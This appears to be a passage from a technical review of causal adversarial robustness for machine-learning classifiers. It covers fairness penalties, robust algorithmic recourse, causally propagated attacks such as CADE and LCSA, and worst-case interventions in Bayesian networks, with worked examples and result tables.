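Ehyaei and colleagues define a classifier as fair if its outputs for two people never differ by more than the distance between them. They prove that such a classifier is also counterfactually fair and robust to small causal changes in the continuous features. Counterfactual fairness means that twins receive the same decision, which follows because the distance between them is zero.

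Neither property alone guarantees fairness in their sense. Their counterexample uses the income and savings equations with weights (1, 1), a threshold of 5 and a protected attribute that affects nothing. Twins always get the same decision, but a tiny change can reverse the decision for people close to the threshold. A bank that decided by group alone would be the opposite case. It would be perfectly robust to changes in income and savings, but it would treat every pair of twins differently.

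*Robustness Implies Fairness in Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Ehyaei, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) seems to assert the reverse, describing individual fairness as a special case of adversarial robustness. The two results are compatible because they use different neighbourhoods. A classifier that is robust over a neighbourhood that includes twins has to treat twins alike, but one that is robust only to changes in income and savings does not.

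A yes-or-no classifier on continuous features can't fully satisfy the definition unless it gives everyone the same answer, because two people on either side of its decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. Ehyaei and colleagues therefore measure the share of people whose neighbourhood contains someone with the opposite decision. For a linear classifier and linear equations, these people lie in a band along the boundary.

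They also show that for a linear classifier to treat all twins alike, the total effect of the protected attribute on the score must be zero. They take this to mean that the classifier can use only features that the attribute doesn't affect, but that is too strict, because effects on different features can cancel. In the example above, group membership affects both income and savings, yet a classifier with weights (1, −1) gives the man and his twin the same score of 2.

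Their training method, CAPIFY, penalises errors on twins and sensitivity to small changes. They tested it on Adult, a demographic dataset, and COMPAS, which contains data on criminal defendants. The last three columns show the share of people whose decision flips somewhere within a neighbourhood of radius 0.05.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Flips, all changes | Flips between twins | Flips from small changes alone |
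|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, standard | 80% | 21% | 18% | 4% |
| Adult, ordinary adversarial training | 80% | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Adult, CAPIFY | 78% | 7% | 3% | 5% |
| COMPAS, standard | 68% | 21% | 17% | 4% |
| COMPAS, ordinary adversarial training | 68% | 18% | 14% | 4% |
| COMPAS, CAPIFY | 63% | 6% | 1% | 4% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from treating twins alike, and robustness to small perturbations is almost unchanged. Ordinary adversarial training does little for twins because its perturbation budget doesn't cover them. On a synthetic dataset with nonlinear equations, CAPIFY reduced flips from 57% to 38%, but accuracy fell from 71% to 45%, worse than always guessing the more common label. Ehyaei and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty doesn't guarantee a fair classifier. The twins come from assumed equations, so a classifier can pass this test and still treat the real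 counterfactuals differently.

### Why the cheapest advice fails

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues developed counterfactual neighbourhoods to study algorithmic recourse, or advice for rejected applicants. A bank might promise a loan to an applicant who increases their savings by a set amount. By the time the applicant has saved the money, their employer may have cut their hours slightly, and the classifier may reject them again. The change could be bad luck, a measurement error or deliberate manipulation. Other work, such as *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (2025), considers advice that fails because the model changes rather than the applicant's circumstances.

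Their main theorem shows that the cheapest successful advice always fails for someone in the applicant's neighbourhood, however small ε is. It has three conditions:

- The cost of the advice is strictly convex in the recommended change and lowest when there is no change.
- If the applicant can make a certain change, they can also make any fraction of it.
- Every equation adds its noise term to a function of the direct causes.

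The first condition is stricter than necessary, because the argument only requires that a smaller change has a lower cost. The l1 cost used in the paper's experiments meets this requirement, although it is not strictly convex. The third condition holds automatically if no feature affects another, so the theorem also covers non-causal recourse.

The theorem holds because the advice that requires the smallest change takes the applicant exactly to the decision boundary. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least 6. The man with an income of 3 and savings of 1 has a total of 4. If he raises his income by 1, his savings also rise by 1, and he reaches 6. He would have to add 2 to reach 6 through savings alone, so the bank advises him to raise his income by 1. But if a small rent increase lowers his savings by 0.01, following the advice gets him only to 5.99, and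 the bank rejects him.

The proof generalises this by contradiction. Suppose the advice that takes the least effort also worked for everyone in the neighbourhood, including someone who starts slightly further from approval. Then the original applicant could do slightly less than advised, end up where that neighbour does, and still be approved, so the original advice did not take the least effort.

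To make the advice robust, the bank has to set a target beyond the boundary. For linear classifiers and linear equations, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prove that robust advice is the same as ordinary advice with the threshold raised by the largest causal shift, which is 2.236ε here. With ε = 0.1, the man must reach 6.224, so he must raise his income by 1.112 instead of 1. Using the bounded shift of 1.414ε would give him too small a margin.

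Robust advice may not exist. If a classifier alternates between approval and rejection in strips narrower than ε, everyone has a route to approval, but none of these routes is robust. When the equations are linear and people can change every feature, robust advice exists for everyone as long as one applicant's whole neighbourhood is approved, since the others can aim for that applicant's position.

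### Tests on five datasets

The experiments used logistic regression and neural networks on five datasets. The team based its advice on a causal model for COMPAS, Adult and a semi-synthetic loan dataset, but treated the features as independent for German credit records and data on reoffending in North Carolina. For people whom the classifier had rejected, the team generated the advice that required the least change, then used Carlini and Wagner's attack to find the smallest additive intervention that made the advice fail.

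Shifts of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² standard deviations were enough to invalidate the advice. In the Adult data, where age has a standard deviation of 13.6 years, a shift of that size in age alone would be between seven minutes and seven weeks. Advice for linear classifiers was the most fragile, because an optimiser can find almost exactly the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. For neural networks, the search is less precise and often stops a little past the boundary.

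The robust version worked for every linear classifier. The smallest shifts that made the advice fail were just above the chosen ε, so applicants didn't have to do more than necessary. For neural networks, it worked at ε of 0.001 and 0.01, but some of the advice failed at 0.1 and 0.5. The method has to search the neighbourhood for the worst case, which it is more likely to miss when the neighbourhood is larger.

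The team also trained classifiers to behave almost linearly near the data and to rely less on features people can't change. This increased the share of people with robust advice by up to 100% at ε = 0.1. Accuracy fell by up to 3% on two datasets and didn't fall on the other three. Classifiers that used only features people can change also made robust advice easier to find, but they often predicted poorly.

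These results don't show that causal attacks are more damaging than bounded ones. The advice that required the least effort was also fragile on the two non-causal datasets, and it would be fragile under almost any kind of uncertainty. The causal model matters for working out how large a margin the applicant needs and which changes will achieve it.

### Is it only a change of coordinates?

In the income and savings model, a propagated perturbation is equivalent to a bounded perturbation of different variables, the noise terms. Adding Δ to the equations has the same effect as adding Δ to the noise terms, a step that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use in their proofs. If S is the function that turns noise terms into features, then attacking a classifier f within the counterfactual neighbourhood is the same as attacking f(S(u)) within an ordinary ball around the noise terms u. Standard methods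 therefore still work, so the team could use projected gradient steps and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

Propagated perturbations therefore require no new theory of attacks, provided that the analyst can translate between features and noise terms. The distinction still matters because robust accuracy for changes in the features doesn't determine robust accuracy for changes in the noise terms, as the two classifiers above show.

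The translation requires invertible equations. The equation for a yes-or-no feature usually isn't invertible, because many values of its noise term produce the same answer. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2023) point out a related problem with protected attributes in *Causal Fair Metric*: once changing such an attribute counts as zero distance, several different records occupy the same point, and the map has no inverse. They also note that adding to a feature is equivalent to adding to its noise term only if the noise is additive. If savings equalled income times the noise term U2, adding 0.1 to U2 for someone with an income of 3 would change their savings by 0.3, not 0.1.

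The translation also requires the correct graph. In the reversed model from earlier, savings determine income and the data look exactly the same, but the largest causal shifts for the two classifiers are 1.80ε and 1.12ε instead of 2.24ε and ε. The graph doesn't matter, however, if we measure each shift in standard deviations of its noise term. In this linear model with normal noise, both graphs then give the same ellipse, which the analyst can calculate from the correlations alone. Outside such special cases, the analyst needs the equations, and *Causal Fair Metric* proves that no amount of observational data can replace them, even with a known graph.

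That paper proposes learning the distances from examples instead. On Adult, a network trained on exact distances predicted whether two records were within 0.1 of each other with 95% accuracy. Training on only "near" or "far" labels gave 82% accuracy. But the team calculated both the distances and the labels from an assumed causal model, so the experiment doesn't show how an analyst without such a model would get them.

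The objection fails for mechanism changes because no single budget per person covers the whole population. Suppose new pension rules lead people to save only half of their additional income, so that savings = ½ income + U2. This is equivalent to lowering U2 by 1.5 for someone with an income of 3 and by 5 for someone with an income of 10, while nothing changes for someone with an average income.

A budget for the whole population can cover some of these cases. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025), which tests simplified versions of causal models, limits how far the distribution of noise terms can move. An error in an equation then looks like additional noise, so protection against shifts in the noise also gives some protection against moderate errors in the equations. In the pension example, the root-mean-square shift is only 0.5. This extends the sceptic's argument to mild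 mechanism changes, but the budget limits how far a distribution moves instead of how much each input changes.

Some mechanism changes don't alter the inputs at all. If a recession makes people with the same income and savings more likely to default, the bank receives the same records it would have received otherwise. The perturbation has size zero in any coordinates, but the bank makes more mistakes.

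## How does an attacker change one feature and account for its effects?

An attacker builds a propagated perturbation by choosing a feature to change and then working out what else would change with it. Cai and colleagues' method, CADE (counterfactual adversarial examples), does both steps but requires the attacker to know the causal graph. Zhou and colleagues estimate the causal links from data instead.

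### Which features are worth changing?

With every coefficient and noise variance equal to 1, the bank's estimate of savings was

½ income + ½ net worth − ½ inheritance

The table applies the reasoning of Cai and colleagues to an attacker who raises one variable by 2.

| Variable raised by 2 | Change in prediction, effects ignored | Change in prediction, effects propagated | Change in true savings |
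|---|---|---|---|
| Net worth (child) | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Inheritance (co-parent) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Income (parent) | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Savings (target) | 0 | +1 | +2 |

A forger who inflates net worth moves the prediction by 1 without changing real savings. Inheritance is a worse target. Raising it alone would lower the prediction by 1, but a real inheritance also adds 2 to net worth, which cancels that effect.

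Extra income raises the prediction and true savings by the same amount, so the bank's prediction is still correct. Money paid straight into savings causes an error because the prediction rises by only half as much as savings, but Cai and colleagues don't let their attacker change the target directly.

They prove a version of this for nonlinear models as well. In the bank's case, the ideal prediction depends on two mechanisms:

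p(savings | everything else) ∝ p(savings | income) × p(net worth | savings, inheritance)

The mechanism for inheritance doesn't involve savings, so it drops out of the formula. The ideal prediction therefore stays correct when an attacker changes how inheritances arise, as long as net worth responds as usual. Changing the mechanism for net worth, however, replaces the second factor. If the new net worth is unrelated to savings, the best weights become (1, 0, 0), but the bank keeps using its old ones.

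The proof assumes a predictor that matches the true conditional distribution exactly. A neural network trained on few large inheritances could still make a large error on a ten-million-dollar inheritance.

A successful CADE example is also only partly consistent with the causal model, because the attack deliberately breaks the equation for the feature it changes while keeping the equations for everything downstream.

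### How CADE builds an example

Suppose a customer has an income of 1, savings of 2, an inheritance of 1 and a net worth of 4. The bank predicts savings of 2, which is correct. To raise her inheritance by 2, the attacker follows the three steps for computing a counterfactual:

1. Recover the noise. Her net worth exceeds her savings plus inheritance by 1, so U3 = 1.
2. Intervene. Set her inheritance to 3.
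3. Recompute the descendants. Net worth = 2 + 3 + 1 = 6.

The prediction is still 2. If the attacker sets her net worth to 6 instead, the prediction rises to 3. Net worth has no descendants, so no other features need updating.

For larger models, CADE writes all the equations at once as

g(x) = Aᵀg(x) + u

where A is a matrix of link strengths and g is an invertible function of the features. The noise is then u = (I − Aᵀ)g(x). CADE uses hard interventions and repeats the recomputation as many times as the graph has levels, which carries the change to the last descendant.

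A white-box attacker takes a gradient step on the chosen features only, clips the change to a budget, recomputes the features' descendants, and repeats. A black-box attacker can build the examples on a substitute model, or use no model and give the chosen features random values.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with two parents of the target y (P1 and P2), a co-parent CP and two children:

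C1 = CP + 4y + noise
C2 = C1 + y + noise

Interventions on the co-parent had no effect on either a linear model or a small neural network. Interventions on C1 caused large errors, which were larger when the attack also updated C2.

The best linear predictor shows why. With all noise variances equal to 1, it is

[P1 + P2 + 4(C1 − CP) + (C2 − C1)] / 18

Raising C1 alone by 1 increases the first difference and reduces the second, so the prediction moves by 3/18. If C2 rises too, only the first difference changes, and the prediction moves by 4/18. Propagating the change to C2 makes this attack a third stronger, whereas propagation removed the effect completely in the inheritance example.

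### Images and their latent variables

Image data has no separate value for a feature such as shadow length, so CADE works on latent variables, the unrecorded quantities that determine the image. An encoder network estimates them from the image, the attacker intervenes on them as before, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. The image is an effect of every latent variable, so all the others count as co-parents of the target. Cai and colleagues prove that the ideal prediction can change only if the intervention changes the joint distribution of the latent variables. They argue that such a change nearly always alters the prediction, except when effects cancel by coincidence.

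The attack was run on two image datasets. In Pendulum, the angles of a pendulum and a light determine the length and position of a shadow, and the classifier predicts the pendulum's angle. The two shadow variables are therefore children of the target, and the light's angle is a co-parent. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the classifier predicts whether a person is young. One altered face looks more feminine but is still balding, a combination that is rare in the training data.

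The table shows how often each attack changed the classifier's answer. The first four attacks were built on an undefended ResNet-50, a common image network. The attacker couldn't access the "Defended" model, a ResNet-50 with adversarial training against PGD.

| Attack | Pendulum, undefended | Pendulum, defended | Faces, undefended | Faces, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 0.3% | 100% | 0.5% |
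| Auto-PGD, l1 budget | 100% | 57.2% | 92.5% | 0.5% |
| Colour shift | 100% | 37.2% | 77.0% | 24.1% |
| CADE | 99.4% | 98.6% | 75.8% | 47.0% |
| CADE with random values, no model | 87.6% | 87.3% | 25.9% | 25.8% |

CADE has no advantage over PGD when the attacker knows the model. On faces it does worse, which Cai and colleagues attribute to an incomplete causal graph. CADE does much better against the defended network, but the two attacks had very different limits. PGD could change each pixel by about 3% of its range, while CADE could change each latent variable by 30% of its range on Pendulum and 70% on CelebA. The results show that the defence, which covered only small pixel changes, gives little protection against large changes in an image's content. They can't show how much of CADE's success comes from following the causal links.

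The Pendulum task is also unusually sensitive to small errors. It divides a range of 45 degrees into 50 classes, so if the intervals are equal, an error of less than one degree can change the label. Small flaws in the decoder's pictures could be enough to cause such an error.

A second experiment suggests that they often are. Cai and colleagues replaced the decoder with the simulator that had drawn the original images, then changed the light angle at random. The simulator drew the correct shadows, and almost none of these images fooled the classifier, as the theory predicts, whereas random changes to the light angle had succeeded 58% to 59% of the time with the learned decoder. Changes to the shadow also worked with the simulator, so the results still support attacking child variables. The evidence that the faces still look the same age is weaker, since it consists of sample images.

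### Learning the causal links from data

Cai and colleagues call obtaining the causal model an open challenge. Most attacks on tabular data avoid needing one by adapting image methods. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, counts 13 such adaptations among 19 gradient-based attacks, and notes that complex relations between features often require more specialised methods.

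The attack of Zhou and colleagues, LCSA (likelihood-constrained structural attack), begins by fitting ten causal models to random resamples of the data. In each model, small neural networks predict every feature from its parents. Training selects the parents as well, with a penalty that discourages loops, and the attack keeps only the strongest 10% of the links. It then changes the features in causal order:

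δ_j = ν_j + average over the models of [f_j(changed parents) − f_j(original parents)]

Here ν_j is the attacker's direct shift to feature j, and the average is the effect of changes to the feature's parents. Income therefore changes by ν1 and savings by ν1 + ν2, the same changes as in a counterfactual neighbourhood. During the search, a categorical feature can be a mixture of categories, and the attack rounds it to the most likely one at the end.

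Unlike a counterfactual neighbourhood, LCSA limits the final change δ, including the inherited part, so every LCSA example is also an ordinary bounded perturbation. The formula also allows every such perturbation, because the attacker can subtract the inherited part from any desired δ to find the ν that produces it.

The formula does change the search. If a classifier uses savings but not income, its slope with respect to income is zero, so PGD's steps leave income unchanged. LCSA computes a nonzero slope for income because higher income raises savings. Zhou and colleagues argue that this helps LCSA escape from points where PGD gets stuck.

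A second budget restricts which examples count. LCSA gives every record a score based on how unlikely it is under the learned models, and an attack may raise this score by at most γ. For a numerical feature, the score contains

(actual value − value predicted from its parents)² / (2 × noise variance)

For the man with an income of 3 and savings of 1, the savings term is (1 − 3)²/2 = 2. If the attacker raises his income to 4 and leaves his savings at 1, the term rises to (1 − 4)²/2 = 4.5. If his savings also rise to 2 in response, the term stays at (2 − 4)²/2 = 2.

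This budget doesn't always depend on which features are causes and which are effects. In the linear model with normal noise, the reversed graph gives every record the same likelihood as the original, so the budget allows the same changes under both graphs.

This constraint can also be fairly loose. In the main experiments, γ is the median score of the training records. If the equations were exact and the noise normal, γ would be about 31 for a table with 63 numerical features. A single feature could then move almost eight standard deviations from its predicted value, provided it started at that value and nothing else changed. The limit on δ may stop the attack earlier.

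### How well LCSA performs

Zhou and colleagues attacked five types of neural network on five datasets covering phishing links (URL), loans, botnet traffic, survival in intensive care, and malware. Features ranged from 0 to 1, and the budget was 0.5 under either the l2 or the l∞ norm. The combinations of network, dataset and norm gave 50 settings.

The main competing attack was CAPGD, from *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024). It is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size and enforces handwritten rules. If a rule defines a feature by a formula, CAPGD recalculates that feature after each step, which is already a simple form of propagation.

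LCSA produced the lowest robust accuracy in 45 of the 50 settings, 41 of them outright. The other four were ties on the botnet data, where no attack changed any result and accuracy stayed at 95.3%. On the URL data with the l2 budget, LCSA reduced the accuracy of a network called TabTransformer from 93.6% to 2.1%, while CAPGD reduced it to 11.3%.

The examples also transferred to models that LCSA can't attack directly because they have no gradients. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, fell from 97.4% to 32.4% on the URL data. The next best attack, an evolutionary search called MOEVA, reduced it to 37.1%.

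### Is the comparison fair?

An example counts as a success only if it fools the classifier and is valid; otherwise it is scored as a correct classification. Zhou and colleagues add the likelihood budget to the handwritten rules that Simonetto and colleagues use to judge validity. This budget comes from the same learned models that guide LCSA, and the other attacks weren't designed to meet it.

The likelihood test may explain some large differences between the two papers. With the same l2 budget, TabTransformer's robust accuracy on the URL data under MOEVA was 18.2% in Simonetto and colleagues' experiments and 54.1% in Zhou and colleagues'. But under CAPGD it hardly changed, at 10.9% and 11.3%, so the test didn't make every rival attack less effective.

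Zhou and colleagues also left out CAA, which runs CAPGD and then MOEVA on the cases that remain. They reasoned that their comparison already included both components, but the combination is stronger than either. In the 20 l2 settings that the papers share, CAA's published results are better than LCSA's in five, worse in 13 and tied in two. CAA didn't have to meet the likelihood budget, so comparing these results favours it.

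Two checks don't depend on LCSA's own models. One counts how many examples break at least one handwritten rule, before any attack's final corrections.

| Dataset | LCSA | CAPGD | Lowest among the other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 4.1% | 25.7% | 23.6% |
| Loans | 22.6% | 48.9% | 45.6% |
| Botnet traffic | 51.5% | 65.7% | 63.2% |
| Intensive care | 13.1% | 34.6% | 42.3% |
| Malware | 7.5% | 18.7% | 22.1% |

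The other check is an anomaly detector trained on unaltered data. It flagged 19.4% of LCSA's successful URL examples and 61.4% of CAPGD's. So LCSA produces more plausible records, but on the botnet data, half of its records still break a known rule. Robust accuracy under LCSA would probably be higher there if those examples counted as failed attacks.

### Checking against known equations

Nobody knows the true equations behind real data, so Zhou and colleagues generated four small datasets from their own equations. They then measured the structural consistency error, the average squared gap between each feature's value and the value its true equation gives.

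| Causal graph | LCSA: robust accuracy | LCSA: error | CAPGD: robust accuracy | CAPGD: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 13.9% | 0.14 | 8.3% | 1.59 |
| Two causes of one effect | 16.2% | 0.11 | 19.5% | 2.28 |
| One cause of two effects | 16.7% | 0.08 | 14.8% | 2.01 |
| Feedback loop | 15.3% | 0.64 | 18.7% | 2.15 |

On the chain, CAPGD fools the classifier more often but breaks the equations much more severely. The measure also counts the attacker's direct change as an error, so it doesn't measure propagation alone. If an attacker shifts the second feature of the chain by 0.4 and updates everything downstream perfectly, the error is still 0.4²/4 = 0.04. Changing only the first feature and letting the effects follow would add no error.

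A more serious problem is that the features determine the label, so an attack can change the true label. In the chain, x2 = 2x1 and x3 = x2 + 0.5x1, apart from noise, and the label is 1 if x3 + log(x2 + 1) is at most 1. When x1 is 0.2, the sum is 0.84 and the label is 1. Raising x1 to 0.4 and updating the other features brings the sum to 1.59, so the true label becomes 0. This change has an l2 length of about 0.35 after scaling, which is within the budget of 0.5. A classifier that changes its answer here is correct, but robust accuracy counts the change as an error.

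Cai and colleagues first require an attacker to avoid changing the target's causes, but LCSA has no step for this. The same problem could affect the real datasets. For example, changing an intensive-care patient's vital signs could change their chance of survival. Phishing data is less likely to have this problem, because a link remains malicious however its author rewrites it.

### What happens if the graph is wrong?

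An attacker with a wrong graph may choose the wrong feature or miss some effects of changing it. If the forger believed that net worth determines savings, they would avoid changing net worth, the bank's weakest point, because they would expect the change to alter the truth. If they overlooked the link from inheritance to net worth, they would raise inheritance alone and move the prediction by 1. The attack would work, but the record would show a larger inheritance without the corresponding increase in net worth.

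Zhou and colleagues deliberately damaged LCSA's learned graphs to test how much this would weaken the attack. On the graph with one cause of two effects, removing 40% of the links raised robust accuracy from 16.7% to 29.5%, so the attack still worked most of the time. The attack was more sensitive to missing links on the chain, where it stayed strong only with up to about 20% of them removed. Each graph has only three links, so removing 40% means losing about one.

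Reversing links in the causal graph hurt the attack's realism more than its success. On the graph where one cause has two effects, robust accuracy stayed below 35%, but the consistency error rose to 9.2. CAPGD, which uses no causal graph, had an error of 2.01 on the same data. An attacker who has the directions wrong can still fool the classifier, but may produce less realistic records than one who ignores causes.

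Errors in the equations had a smaller effect. Adding noise with a scale of 0.1 raised robust accuracy on the same graph to 22.2%, and the attack weakened noticeably only above 0.4. Zhou and colleagues estimate the noise in their learned models at about 0.12, roughly a third of that level.

### Training on propagated perturbations

Adversarial training can use these attacks in place of PGD. With LCSA examples in training, TabTransformer's robust accuracy on the URL data rose from 2.1% to 88.9% under the l2 attack. Its accuracy on unaltered records fell from 93.6% to 91.5%, and no model in the study lost more than about three points.

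These models trained on LCSA, so it is no longer the best test of them. MOEVA reduced the same TabTransformer to 84.2%. On the intensive-care data, the CaFA attack reduced another network, TabNet, to 65.8%, compared with 75.5% under LCSA. Training on LCSA also protects the models fairly well against other attacks, but testing with LCSA alone overstates that protection.

The training's effect on false alarms is also unclear. Simonetto and colleagues attack only the records that matter most to an attacker, such as phishing links, and measure accuracy on those. A model that labelled every link as phishing would score 100% on this measure. Something like this may have happened in their tests of ordinary adversarial training, where TabNet's accuracy on unaltered records rose to 99.5% on the URL data but fell to 0.0% on loans. Zhou and colleagues start from the same clean accuracies on the four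 shared datasets, which suggests they use the same measure. If so, their results don't show how many harmless links the defended models block.

Ehyaei and colleagues had less success when they trained directly on the worst case in each person's causal neighbourhood, including counterfactual twins. On synthetic data with nonlinear equations, the share of people vulnerable to small changes fell from 41% to 24%, but accuracy fell from 71% to 34%, which is worse than random guessing. On the loan data, accuracy fell from 85% to 67%, while the vulnerable share fell only from 23% to 19%. They attribute the poor accuracy to known difficulties with this kind of training, which led them to develop CAPIFY.

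In some systems, the defender knows how features are linked because its own engineers wrote the calculations. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) studies card fraud at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. A fraudster controls raw fields such as the amount, time, card and location. The model also uses features calculated from them, such as the total spent on a card in the past hour. If that total is 1,200 and the fraudster reduces one of the payments in it from 100 to 50, the new total must be 1,150. Other features are harder to update. Changing the time of a payment changes which other payments fall within the same window, so the team trained separate models to estimate the result.

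The attack budget reflects what each change costs a fraudster, based on interviews with experts. Faking a location scores 4 points out of 100, while switching to a completely different stolen card scores 49. The attack alters only fraudulent payments, which remain fraudulent whatever their fields contain, so their true label can't change.

Without attacks, the defended model performed 4% to 7% worse than the original. Under moderate attacks, the training prevented a loss of about 30%, and under the most aggressive ones the undefended model did no better than random guessing. Melo and colleagues chose the costs to illustrate the method, so a real fraudster's preferred attack may differ.

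## What happens when an attacker changes how the data arise?

Suppose 10% of drivers are high-risk, every high-risk driver runs up large medical claims, and nobody else does. An insurer predicts low costs for anyone who has taken a driving class. If 20% of high-risk drivers have taken one, it wrongly predicts low costs for 2% of all drivers. The insurer then offers a discount for taking the class, and more high-risk drivers enrol. If all of them do, the error rises to 10% of all drivers.

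The mechanism that determines who takes the class has changed, but the classifier applies the same rule as before. Checking records one at a time can't reveal the problem, because everyone who claims to have taken the class did take it.

### Interventions on a causal Bayesian network

Wang and colleagues describe such systems with a causal Bayesian network. Its graph is like an SCM's, but each variable has a probability table instead of an equation. The table has one row for every combination of values of the variable's direct causes, and each row gives the probabilities of the variable's own values. In the example, the table for the class has one row for high-risk drivers, who have a 20% chance of enrolling, and another for everyone else.

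They define two kinds of intervention:

- A parametric intervention replaces the tables of chosen variables and leaves the arrows alone. Raising the 20% to 100% is one.
- A structural intervention can also change which variables are the direct causes, provided the graph still has no loops. If the discount appeals mainly to people with past accidents, for instance, the class gains an arrow from accident history.

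Fixing a variable with the do-operator is a special case of a parametric intervention, in which every row of the variable's conditional probability table puts all its probability on the same value. An analyst who tests only fixed values can miss the worst intervention. Wang and colleagues show this with an insurer whose classifier predicts low risk for drivers who have taken a class and either are young with a budget car or are over 25 with a luxury car. Among people who have taken the class, about 12.7% of luxury-car drivers and 12.5% of budget-car drivers have accidents. If everyone takes the class and drives a luxury car, only the older half of drivers get a low-risk prediction, and 6.35% of all drivers have accidents despite being predicted low risk. If everyone takes the class but young people drive budget cars and older people drive luxury ones, everyone gets a low-risk prediction and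 that rate rises to 12.6%. An insurer that tolerates a rate of up to 10% would have approved the classifier after the first test.

To study the classifier and its environment together, Wang and colleagues add the classifier's output to the network as one more variable, Ŷ. Its parents are the classifier's inputs, and its table simply records which prediction each combination of inputs produces. Any kind of mistake is then an event e in this augmented network, such as "Ŷ is low and the true cost is high". Interventional robustness is the highest probability of that event over a set I of interventions:

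IntRob(I, e) = maximum over N′ in I of p(e) in the altered network N′

Despite the name, a high value means the classifier is fragile. In the driving-class example, the value is 10% if the attacker can change who takes the class.

### Why the worst case is hard to find

In that example, the share of missed drivers is 0.1q, where q is the share of high-risk drivers who take the class, so it is highest at q = 1. The same reasoning works for larger networks because the probability of a mistake is linear in each row of each table. Some worst-case intervention therefore puts all the probability in each row on a single value, so the attacker only has to choose one value per row.

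That makes the number of options finite, but it can still be enormous. In one test by Wang and colleagues, an attacker can change six variables in a car insurance network, whose tables contain 248 entries. This gives about 10³⁶ interventions.

They prove that finding the worst one is about as hard as maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference by translating each problem into the other. MAP inference finds the most probable combination of values for some chosen variables given the observed evidence, after summing over all the other variables.

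To solve a MAP problem with a method for interventional robustness, we give each chosen variable a dial, which the attacker can set to any value, and a checker, which is true when the variable matches its dial. The probability that every checker is true and the evidence occurs is then the quantity that MAP inference maximises. To solve a robustness problem with MAP inference, we turn each row that the attacker controls into a variable whose values are all equally likely. Choosing the most probable values for these variables then amounts to choosing the contents of each row. Neither translation makes the network unmanageably larger.

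So causal interventions add no difficulty beyond that of MAP inference, but MAP inference is already very hard. *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2022) notes that calculating even a single probability in a Bayesian network is #P-complete. That makes it as hard as a large class of counting problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate upper and lower bounds on the worst case.

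### Bounds from above and below

The upper bound uses an arithmetic circuit, a graph of additions and multiplications that computes probabilities in the network. Each addition combines the possible values of one variable. For the driving class, the circuit computes

0.1 × [0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0] + 0.9 × 0 = 0.02

The outer addition covers high-risk and low-risk drivers. The one in brackets covers high-risk drivers who take the class, all of whom the insurer misses, and those who don't, none of whom it misses. To find the upper bound, the algorithm makes two changes:

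1. It replaces the probabilities in the attacker's tables with 1.
2. Wherever an addition covers the values of a variable the attacker controls, it takes the largest term instead of the sum.

The bracket becomes max(1, 0) = 1, and the result is 0.1, which is exact. One pass through the circuit is enough for any number of interventions. The circuit must process a variable's direct causes before the variable itself, because the attacker's choice can depend on them.

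In general the bound can be too high, and Wijk and colleagues show why with a fictional disease. At most 10% of patients have a severe strain. Of those with the severe strain, half test positive and between 40% and 80% have symptoms. Doctors treat patients who test positive and have symptoms, and also patients who test negative and have none. The algorithm computes that at most 7% of all patients have the severe strain and go untreated.

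The true worst case is 5%. Since the test is a coin toss for severe cases, it disagrees with the symptoms half the time, whatever the symptom rate. The algorithm gets 7% because it reaches the symptom table twice, once after a positive test and once after a negative one. It picks a symptom rate of 40% the first time and 80% the second, although the rate can't depend on the test result. If the circuit dealt with symptoms before test results, it would pick the rate only once and return 5%.

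Wijk and colleagues prove that this is the only reason the upper bound can exceed the true worst case. The bound is the exact worst case for a more powerful attacker, whose choice for each variable can depend on every variable earlier in the circuit's ordering. It therefore also holds if the graph wrongly omits arrows from those earlier variables into the ones the attacker controls.

Any intervention gives a valid lower bound, because the worst case is at least as bad as that intervention. Wang and colleagues use best-response search to look for a damaging one. The search treats each row of the attacker's tables as a player in a game where all players share one score, the probability of the mistake. The players take turns switching to whichever value raises that probability most, and the search ends when no single switch raises it. The search can miss a more damaging intervention that requires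 two switches at once, but the lower bound remains valid, even if the analyst stops the search early.

The table shows bounds for five sets of interventions on four standard test networks. "Missed" means the classifier failed to predict the condition when it was present, and "false alarm" means it predicted the condition when it was absent. All figures are shares of the whole population.

| Network and number of variables changed | Mistake | No intervention | Lower bound | Upper bound |
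|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car insurance, 2 | Missed | 2.5% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Car insurance, 6 | Missed | 2.5% | 32.8% | 34.3% |
| Liver disease, 7 | Missed | 3.7% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Birth asphyxia, 3 | False alarm | 16.3% | 27.6% | 30.7% |
| Andes, 4 | Missed | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.25% |

In the second row, the case with 10³⁶ interventions, the bounds are 1.6 percentage points apart. Each took at most a few seconds to compute once the circuit was ready, whereas an earlier method of sensitivity analysis would have needed about ten million passes through a circuit. The bounds are less informative for Andes, where the search found no harmful intervention but the upper bound still allows the error rate to almost double.

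The method can also rule out harm. When the attacker could change only the insurance network's variables for anti-theft devices, damage to the customer's car, and the cost of other cars, both bounds stayed at 2.5%.

### The car insurance case

Wang and colleagues' main case study uses the same insurance network. The insurer uses customers' age, driving history and make of car to predict which of them will have medical costs above one thousand. It trains a naive Bayes classifier, which treats these inputs as independent once the cost category is known. Without any intervention, 7.2% of customers have high costs. The classifier wrongly predicts low costs for 2.5% of all customers, or about a third of those with high costs.

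Customers might hide past accidents, buy a different car, or change the cushioning that protects the people inside. The study models these actions as structural interventions. The table gives upper bounds on the share of all customers who have high costs and on the share who have high costs that the classifier misses.

| What customers can change | Missed high-cost customers | All high-cost customers |
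|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Driving history | 7.2% | 7.2% |
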